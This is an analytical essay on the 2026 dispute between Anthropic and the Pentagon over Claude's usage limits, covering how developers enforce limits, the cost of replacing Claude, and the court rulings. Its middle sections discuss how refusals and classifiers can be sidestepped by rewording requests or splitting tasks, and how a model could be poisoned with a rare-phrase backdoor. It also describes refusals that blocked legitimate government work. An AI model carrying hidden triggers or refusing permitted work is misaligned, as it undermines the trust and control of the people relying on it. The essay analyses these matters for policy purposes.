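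In the dispute over Claude, this criticism counts equally against letting a company decide what the armed forces may do and against letting officials settle the matter by threatening a supplier. Khlaaf, who distrusts the developers' safeguards, is also troubled that private corporations are making decisions in warfare that belong to states. Daniel Castro's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (ITIF, 2026) likewise argues that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should decide questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons.

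The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a buyer can influence a system's design by turning legal and policy aims into technical requirements, whereas legal reviews of weapons determine whether a military may use a system that already exists. This argument for purchasing is strongest when the buyer wants the restrictions. In the dispute over Claude, the supplier wanted them and the buyer was trying to remove them, so better purchasing practice would not have settled it.

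The practical argument for contractual limits is that Congress has not yet settled these questions. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance laws apply whatever a contract says, but they left room for the purchases of Americans' data that the March wording addresses. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the AI provisions in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 mostly set up groups to write frameworks and standards, along with several pilot programs. Until Congress goes further, if a developer gives up a contractual limit on a use, there may be no other limit on that use.

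Writing the limits into law would be complicated. An article in Lawfare notes that AI analysis of public information might help intelligence agencies find real threats, and raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties. It also argues that a future president should be free to drop a supplier such as xAI over the company's policies, so a law protecting developers' limits could constrain a government with very different aims.

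A law restricting the military's own conduct would avoid that problem and fit easily with the contracts already in force. If Congress banned a use, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover it. The ban would immediately apply to every developer's model, including those of companies that never asked for a limit.

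## What a developer can see and stop after deployment

A customer can break a contract without the developer finding out. A limit on use is credible only if someone who cares about it can notice or prevent a breach, which is unusually hard on a classified network. The main ways a developer can try are to train the model to refuse, run a safety stack around it, place its own engineers with the customer, or withdraw the service and its updates.

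### Four means of enforcement

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so every copy of the model has them. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow broader principles that the company calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals describes this training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

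A refusal blocks one answer without alerting the developer. The model can assess only the request and any attached material, and an analyst who asks about people's movements one person at a time may never send a request that looks like mass surveillance. A customer without the model's weights can't remove its refusals, but it can reword the request, split the task into harmless-looking parts or use a different model. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

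Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution. The D.C. Circuit, however, counted refusals in favor of the Pentagon's decision to exclude the model, noting that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

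A safety stack can do more than a refusal because it can reveal patterns across many requests. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores each prompt or answer for signs of a forbidden use. The stack can then block the answer or alert a person, who may notice such a pattern. Whoever runs the stack decides what it blocks and can switch it off. On Claude Gov, Anthropic had only the monitor it could not read, while OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety stack for classified work.

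Engineers placed with the customer can notice what prompts don't show, such as how quickly officers approve the model's suggestions. The Intercept found that the February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company's engineers work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region. Their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system. OpenAI says security-cleared safety researchers will also be "in the loop". But it describes their role as improving the system over time, which doesn't sound like approving individual requests.

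The military decides where these engineers go and what they see, and can send them home. Secrecy rules restrict what they may tell colleagues who lack clearance, possibly including the people who would decide whether to end the contract. An engineer who notices a breach can object, but nothing OpenAI has published gives them the power to halt an operation. Engineers may add more to a developer's leverage by making its product hard to replace than by noticing breaches. Emil Michael suggested that Anthropic's engineers had made its product hard to replace.

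A developer can withdraw its model in response to a breach, but it needs a separate way to detect one. If the developer runs the service, it can cut the military off immediately. If it has handed the model over, the military can keep running that version, and the developer can only withhold newer ones. Withholding them has a larger effect with each release the military misses. The government may also try to override a withdrawal.

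### From the developer's cloud to a device in the field

How well each of these works depends heavily on where the model runs.

| | Cloud the developer controls | Classified cloud run by another company | Device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work, and the developer can revise them whenever it likes | Work, but revising them takes a new model that the military agrees to install | Work unless someone with access to the weights trains them away |
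| Safety stack | Developer runs it and reads the results | Depends on the agreement | Limited to what fits on the device, with no reports while it is offline |
| Engineers | Can study the logs from their own offices | See what the military lets them see | Can help with setup, but are unlikely to be there when it is used |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | For Claude, only the next version | Only the next version |

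The developer processes most commercial customers' prompts on computers it controls, so it can investigate a suspicious account and suspend it the same day.

The developer's staff can't log in to a classified cloud from their office. The cloud company runs the machines, the military decides who has access, and the developer may have no connection to the network. What the developer can see and stop therefore depends heavily on its agreement. Anthropic supplied a model and kept no control over the delivered copy, while OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers in the Pentagon's classified deployment. If both descriptions are accurate, two developers doing similar work for the same customer had very different amounts of control.

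A model may run on a device in the field, such as a drone, that has no network connection. The developer would then learn nothing about how the military used the model unless someone later brought back the records. The developer could build in a licence that expires unless it is regularly renewed, but this would in effect let it turn off a weapon remotely, which few commanders would want.

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

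OpenAI says cloud-only deployment and its safety stack will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross OpenAI's red lines. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its contract does not cover.

For many weapons this is a good argument. A drone can't reach a data center when its radio link is jammed, and the largest models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software running on Nvidia chips. A rule that bars OpenAI's models from such devices therefore keeps them out of a type of weapon that already exists.

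A model does not have to be on board a weapon to direct it. The D.C. Circuit, drawing on the case record, describes autonomous warfare as a model identifying a target, determining that the criteria for an attack are met and launching the strike. A model in a data center could do all of this over a working connection, especially against a building, because a short delay matters less when the target can't move. Keeping the model in a data center would therefore not prevent such a use, though OpenAI's contract and classifiers might.

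A cloud model can also inform a strike that a person orders. US Central Command used Claude within the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, where the platform generated targets, ranked them by importance and helped match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). OpenAI's red line concerns directing autonomous weapons, so similar work would not cross it if a person made the final decision. But it is difficult to check whether the person is really making that decision.

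Suppose an officer asks a model to rank forty buildings by military value. A classifier can flag this as targeting, which the contract allows, but it can't determine whether the officer will study each building for an hour or approve the whole list in a minute, or whether other software will pass the top ten straight to a weapon. Surveillance is similarly hard to identify, because a file of phone locations may not show who bought it or which phones belong to Americans. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, so even the user might not notice the breach.

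In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", according to the district court. He had just lost the work to OpenAI, and the memo is not independent evidence of how the system performs. If OpenAI runs classifiers and its staff can read the results, it could catch a crude breach, such as thousands of requests for profiles of named Americans. Anthropic had no way of catching even that. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI can read the results, because the government redacted the contract's section on system oversight.

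### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026, Michael set out the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if the company felt its red lines had been crossed, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors". In a court declaration on March 17, he called it reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

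Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered three days later that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", as *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reported. According to his account in the district court's record, this is because Anthropic's role ends when it hands the model to the military or a contractor. He said the cloud companies and the Pentagon test any new version before it goes into use, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with earlier results and with human ones. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

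The government then changed its argument. In his next declaration, on March 24, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build harmful behavior into a future model. The judge found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to deployed models. She also found that the Pentagon's assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked before imposing the penalty.

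Poisoning is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, and tests that never include the phrase would miss it. But the Pentagon gave the district court no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The suspicion therefore applies equally to OpenAI and Google unless there is a particular reason to distrust Anthropic, and the two sides disagreed about whether there was one.

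The D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing a penalty under a different law, gave more weight to future versions. Anthropic told the court there was no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

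The district court had pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Both courts have a point, because the Pentagon can turn down a version it distrusts but must then use an older one while rivals and adversaries move ahead. Anthropic had real control over Claude, but that control was slow to take effect and fairly easy to see coming, and Anthropic could not have used it to interrupt an operation already under way.

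### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Next Web reported that investigations by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations had concluded the missile was probably a US-made Tomahawk. In June, Manson and Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that Amodei did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he told them.

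In the same interview he said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may have been relying on how Maven normally works, with people approving the targets it suggests. That would be a reasonable guess about a typical strike, but he would still not know whether a human made the final decision in this one.

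His answer is good evidence about how much Anthropic can see after deployment, though it does not show that Claude had any role in the strike. More than three months after a disaster that had drawn worldwide attention, the head of the company could not say whether its product was involved. He had some reason to be guarded, since Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, but his answer fits the sworn evidence that the company can't view the military's prompts.

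Access to the prompts might have shown what Claude suggested, but it would have shown much less about how carefully anyone checked it. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can review targets at once, so this rate does not measure how long each decision took. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned Manson and Chang that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, feared that officers would use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones.

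Congress also had trouble finding out what happened. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Pentagon's investigation of the strike, according to Amnesty International USA.

Anthropic's only remaining way to find out how its model had been used was to ask, as one of its executives did after the Maduro raid in January. Michael's memo cited that inquiry as part of the case against Anthropic, claiming it had "further compounded" the company's hostile posture.

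### Why enforcement worries the buyer

To enforce a limit reliably, a developer needs to see what the customer is doing and be able to stop it. A military that depends on the model has good reason to object to both. Its prompts may reveal an operation before it starts, and a classifier that mistakenly blocks a lawful request does as much damage as a deliberate block. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

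Anthropic had too little control to enforce its limits, yet the Pentagon still treated it as a supplier that might interfere. OpenAI, by its own description, has more technical control than Anthropic ever had on classified networks, including classifiers it can update and staff working alongside the military. If technical control had been the Pentagon's main worry, OpenAI would have looked like the riskier supplier. The clearest difference is that OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to use its control against lawful operations, or OpenAI's control may be weaker than the company suggests.

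The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could eventually be used against OpenAI too. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the legal definition of a supply chain risk depends on what a company does to its product's operation, whatever its motives. A safety stack that blocked a military request might fit that definition. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

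The military and the developer could ease their conflict by separating detection from the power to intervene. A monitor like the one on Claude Gov records risky requests without interrupting anything. If the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could read those records and investigate, the military would not have to fear a shutdown during an operation, and the developer would have some assurance that someone was checking. However, the developer would still have to trust an official inside the department it was trying to limit.

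## How hard it was to replace Claude

Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the military did with Claude, so its bargaining power depended mainly on what the Pentagon would lose by giving Claude up. The removal of Claude between February and October 2026 is the only time that loss has been observed directly for a frontier model in military use. It happened during a war, and most of the evidence comes from officials who wanted the switch to look easy or from users who didn't want to switch.

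### Forecasts from March

Changing the model itself is quick, but everything around it causes delays. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called the change "simple," and the magazine said it takes minutes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that software changes at the department can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. But she also described a fairly shallow deployment, in which Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an agent that carries out tasks on its own, and had no connection to weapons. That should make it easier to remove than a tool that runs other systems.

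The best-known forecast, 12 to 18 months, comes from a Reuters story that Air Force Times carried. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take that long when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor said only that recertifying systems could take months. By March 20, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) was attributing the 18 months to users inside the department and applying it to the whole job, including retraining and rebuilding, although Saunders's estimate covered only certification.

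In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military mainly used Claude there to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarize them, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that US forces were processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. An expert in the Reuters story called the continued use of Claude "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued it, though it could also mean that no alternative was ready.

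### Staff who wanted to keep Claude

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. One IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the move because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. An official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were putting off replacing Claude because they were still using it to build workflows (series of automated tasks). The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ran out.

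Waiting was reasonable for anyone who expected a settlement. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to rebuild its workflows for a rival's model and another 100 to change back, and it thinks there is an even chance that Claude will return. On average, switching at once and changing back if Claude returns would take 150 hours, while waiting would take 50. Contractors similarly had to choose between moving straight to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

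Anthropic therefore kept some leverage as long as staff believed it might return, which gave the Pentagon a reason to present the break as permanent. In May a New York Times reporter asked Emil Michael whether the company could do anything to regain the department's favor. "Not at the Department of War," he answered. He also told Bloomberg Television that talks were on hold because of Anthropic's lawsuit. Whatever his motives, answers like these would have given staff less reason to wait for the company's return.

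The resistance may have been weaker than it sounded in March. From the start of that month, the Pentagon had 25 "power users" in five regional commands test models from OpenAI, Google and others, according to a senior official in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Some of the 25 had expected to prefer Anthropic, but the official said they objected less than the Pentagon had feared. Heavy users have the most to lose from a change, so their acceptance is some evidence that resistance was weak. However, they were testing models for an employer that had already decided to drop Claude, and only the official's summary of their views is public.

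### Three deadlines

Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed that she issued a nearly identical memo on April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. In the second memo she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

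Part of the migration time was spent passing the order down. The Air Force did not issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until May 21. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report any Anthropic products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. The length of the migration therefore overstates how long the technical work took.

Some units moved sooner. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith said the Marine Corps would not be using Claude in the Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Davies had also told commanders to begin with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defense.

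By August, Pentagon officials were saying that Claude's replacement was almost finished, according to a New York Times article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Their account is hard to reconcile with later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Who | How far the move had gone |
|---|---|---|
| March 17 | Cameron Stanley | More than a month before it could begin |
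| Mid-August | Unnamed Pentagon officials | Close to 100 percent of systems that had used Claude Gov; no use left in Maven |
| September 10 | Emil Michael | About 90 percent; all Maven and Palantir work moved "months ago" |
| Early October | The BBC's sources | Claude still in use, including in operations against Iran |
| October 5 | The Pentagon, through the BBC | Use had ended |

The reported share that had moved off Claude fell from nearly 100 percent to about 90 percent in less than a month. The military probably did not go back to Claude in those weeks, so the officials may have been counting different things. Vincent, who reported Michael's figure, quotes him as saying only that "about 90% has transitioned". The figure means little unless we know what it counts. If nine small systems have moved and one large one that handles half of all requests has not, 90 percent of systems have moved,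 but half of the work still depends on Claude.

### Was Claude still in Maven?

Accounts conflict most sharply over Maven, the most important military system that used Claude. Michael and the officials who spoke in August agreed that Maven no longer used it. The BBC's sources said Claude was used in operations against Iran as late as early October, and Maven is the main targeting platform in that war.

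Both accounts could be true. Maven's work might count as "transitioned" once other models did nearly all of it, even if some users could still choose Claude. The military may also have used Claude against Iran through other software. Or one side may be wrong. Michael was defending a decision he had helped make, and any sign of continued dependence would have embarrassed him. The BBC's sources were anonymous and may have known only what their own units did.

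Bloomberg's article in the Star described the military as still relying heavily on Claude in Maven in late May. Officials said in mid-August that this use had stopped. If both are right, most of Maven's work moved off Claude between three and five and a half months after the ban. It seems more likely that some use then continued into the fall than that all use ended in the summer or that heavy reliance lasted until October.

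### Security approval

Saunders had forecast that this step would take 12 to 18 months. According to the Pentagon, rival models had security approval and were doing most of Claude's classified work within about six months. The forecast was reasonable for normal conditions, but here the Pentagon both needed the replacements quickly and had the authority to approve them. The replacements may also have run in cloud environments that the Pentagon had accredited before the dispute.

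An official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If that speed is typical, approval is now a small part of the effort of adopting a new version. The example is weaker evidence of how hard it is to change suppliers, because reviewing an update from a company that has already passed security checks takes less work than admitting a new company, and the example may have come from an unclassified network.

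It is unclear whether officials reached these speeds by removing needless steps or by checking less. If they checked less, the Pentagon switched faster partly by accepting more risk, and that risk would not appear in any budget or schedule.

### Integration and workflows

Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its platform. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with defense and intelligence agencies are potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had a strong reason to do this quickly and perhaps to absorb some of the expense. It is not known how many hours the rebuilding took or who paid for them.

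In the power users' tests, the models gave different answers to the same prompts, and users got better results when they adapted the wording to each model. This confirms that switching models takes work, though the senior official declined to release any measurements. Someone who asks occasional questions may need an afternoon to adjust. A developer with a chain of automated steps has more to do, because a change in the form of one answer can break the next step.

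Developers also told Reuters that they would lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. That sounds like a deeper use of Claude than the chatbot Kahn described, but she was talking about the classified networks, and some of these developers may have been working elsewhere. In a few cases, staff had no immediate replacement. One official said that people were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, a task Claude had previously done.

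### Learning a new model's mistakes

Each model makes its own kinds of errors, and people who use one for months learn which answers to check twice. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that it would rise slightly early in the switch because staff would keep watching for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She thought this mattered most for power users, who had built the most customized workflows.

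The military went through this period during a war in which it was using AI to help choose targets. A missed error in a summary of intelligence reports could have contributed to a wrong decision about a strike. The Pentagon has published no error rates for Claude or the models that replaced it, so outsiders can't tell whether Kahn's prediction came true. The harm from such errors could be anywhere from negligible to the most serious consequence of replacing Claude.

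### Finding Claude in contractors' software

The ban also covered companies' work on defense contracts. Alper (2026) reports in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that contracting officers had 30 days to notify the companies, which then had to certify compliance by the end of the 180 days. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told her that most vendors would find this very hard. A contractor's software might include open-source code that originated at Anthropic, for instance. Breaking Defense noted that software companies often build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application sends its requests to Claude.

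The effort of replacing Claude seems to have varied a good deal between companies. Lockheed Martin said that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single language model for any part of its work. A contractor has an incentive to tell its biggest customer this, but the theory of switching costs also predicts little disruption for a company that already uses an alternative.

In August the Air Force reversed its instruction. It told contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove Anthropic products that connected to its systems for the moment, but warned that the guidance could change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and the department's order absolute. By then, contractors that had promptly followed the first instruction had spent money they could have saved by waiting. The episode also suggests that contractors were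 further behind in removing Claude than the Pentagon was on its own networks, and the October statement may not cover every contractor.

### The missing price

Saunders called the cost of replacing Claude "substantial" but gave no figure, and neither did the officials who said in August and September that the migration was nearly complete. A full figure would have to include Palantir's engineering, new approvals, contractors' searches and the hours that staff spent rebuilding their tools. These costs fall on different budgets, and lost working time might not appear in any of them.

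In the bargaining model, the Pentagon's decision to leave implies only that it valued escaping Anthropic's limits, and the precedent, more than everything it expected to lose. Someone with Michael's objections might accept very large losses to switch, or he may have expected the move to be easy. The decision would have been the same either way, so it does not show that leaving was easy.

How long the replacement took is better documented than how much it cost. About seven months passed between the ban and the announcement that use of Claude had ended. For most of that time, the military had access to both Claude and at least some of its competitors, so it largely avoided being without a working model.

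### Whether the replacements were as good

In March the IT contractor who spoke to Reuters called Claude "the best" and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Officials across the federal government widely shared the view that Anthropic's models were more capable. In September Michael gave the opposite account of Maven. He said people there who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok much faster than either.

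Both could have been right when they spoke, because the models being compared had changed over those six months. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude after February, so Maven's users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude that was several months old. If so, Michael's remark is fair evidence that the replacement served them better than the Claude they had been using, but weak evidence about whether they would have preferred it to the Claude they could have had without the ban.

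Michael, who said the transition had "been great", was also speaking for users who were not there. He named speed as Grok's advantage, which is useful when targets move but doesn't address the contractor's complaint about consistency. The power users' tests could help settle the matter, and the senior official said in May that the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. Even then, 25 people's preferences would not measure accuracy, because people can prefer a model that is fluent or fast and still get worse information from it.

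In Vincent's article, an official who pays for Claude at home also said that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents, connect the model to their email or call it from other software. ChatGPT and Grok would presumably also have been more useful at home. The dispute began before Claude had reached GenAI.mil, so the official's lost hours mostly did not result from removing Claude.

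### Exceptions, and the return of Anthropic at the NSA

Units could ask Davies for an exemption to keep using Claude after the deadline. Only she could grant one, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Each request had to include a plan for reducing the risk. Turner told Alper that he expected a "flurry" of requests. The number she received or approved is not public. It would be a useful measure of dependence, since each approval would mean the Pentagon accepted that no other model was good enough for a particular task.

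One such task, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, emerged within weeks. In April Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at it. The White House began discussing the model's use by federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days after that report, two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was already using the model.

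In August officials confirmed to the New York Times that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, although the Pentagon still barred Claude from intelligence analysis and writing code. The NSA was testing the military's network defenses and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing vulnerabilities would be far harder without the model. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

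The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic therefore varied with the task. Several companies' models could summarize intelligence reports well enough, so Anthropic's lead was small and the Pentagon could switch to another company. In offensive and defensive cyber work, the lead was apparently large enough that part of the department made an exception to the ban. In May Michael predicted that rivals would release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two. Three months later the NSA was still using Mythos, so either rivals had not caught up or the agency was not yet persuaded they had.

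This is the most encouraging part of the episode for a developer that wants to keep limits on use, because a new model can restore leverage it has lost. It is still unclear how much that helped Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives no details of the NSA's terms, so Anthropic may have kept its two limits, dropped them or found that they did not matter for this kind of work. Experimental use by one agency is also much easier to end than daily use by staff across the military who rely on the model.

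The dispute continued despite the exception. On September 2 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it was unclear whether that included the NSA's experiments with Mythos.

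## Government penalties and the court rulings

Like a private customer, the US government can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms. It can also bar the supplier from other companies' defense work or order it to produce. In the bargaining model, such a penalty can make a developer concede even when the buyer has no good alternative, if the developer expects the penalty to stand. The Trump administration used several penalties against Anthropic and threatened another, and two federal courts have ruled on most of them.

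### What each power requires

The Pentagon could simply have ended its two-year contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Nobody in court disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

President Trump's February 27 order to all federal agencies, posted on Truth Social, went much further. He cited no statute and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Officials began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which does no weapons work, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

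In his own post that day, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On a plain reading, a firm that made boots for the Army could not have used Claude to run its civilian web shop. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it pressures a company through the businesses that deal with it.

The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes that each let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts. Both required Hegseth to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

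| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | The same sabotage and insertion, extracting data, or other manipulation |
| Notice | To Congress, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; the agency may delay this if the need is urgent |
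| Reach | Supplies for national security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontractors' work for the agency |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes section 4713 as rarely used.

The Defense Production Act, Hegseth's other threat, works in the opposite direction by letting the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other work. Hegseth never used it, so neither court had to decide whether the act can override a developer's terms of use. An order for a copy of an existing model would resemble an ordinary order for goods. An order to train a new model that refuses less would probably be harder to defend, because the company had chosen not to make that product.

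### A dangerous supplier that the military needed

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic's head of policy said, and the government did not dispute, that Hegseth did not complain that the models were unsafe or insecure. Yet he threatened one measure that would have treated Anthropic as a danger to the military's systems and another that would have treated it as indispensable to the military.

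The Pentagon's later conduct was inconsistent in the same way. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months while banning contractors from using its products. On March 2, in the memo that justified the designation, Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

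The two threats are easier to reconcile if the danger was the limits. A supplier can be both hard to replace and unreliable, and dependence on it makes the unreliability more serious. Michael objected to a company having a say over lawful operations, and the government could have dealt with that either by using the Defense Production Act to remove the limits or by using the designation to remove the supplier. But this explanation doesn't fit the fear of sabotage that government lawyers later relied on, because an official who believed Anthropic might secretly poison its next model would be unlikely to want to force the company to supply it.

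The threatened production order would have kept Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, while the designation meant giving it up. A buyer with no tolerable alternative would normally prefer the order. Hegseth may have chosen the designation because he thought rivals could replace Claude soon enough, doubted that the Defense Production Act would work, or wanted other developers to notice.

### Judge Lin's rulings

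Anthropic filed two challenges on March 9, one for each statute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the section 3252 case, which also challenged the two social media orders. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked all three. It restored the situation before Trump's post and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. She issued her final judgment on August 27.

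Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence was the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had risen. The timing also supported her finding, since the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

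The government made a serious case that it was not punishing Amodei for his public statements. Its lawyers argued that he had publicly advocated AI safety for years without being penalized, and that the dispute began only when Anthropic refused a contract term. They said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without a public statement. They also asked why officials would have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement if they wanted to punish him for making it.

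Lin replied that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. Hegseth first raised the designation after the press had covered the dispute. On the continued talks, Lin thought the evidence plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal after making a public example of the company.

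Anthropic's refusal and the publicity about it came within a few weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The government's lawyers weakened their own case on this point by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have spared the company the penalties. If Lin is right, the refusal to sign can't fully explain them.

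She also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because the government damaged Anthropic's reputation and barred it from federal work without notice or a chance to respond. Officials may act before a hearing in an emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group could otherwise move its money. Lin found no such urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it had time to ask about the risk.

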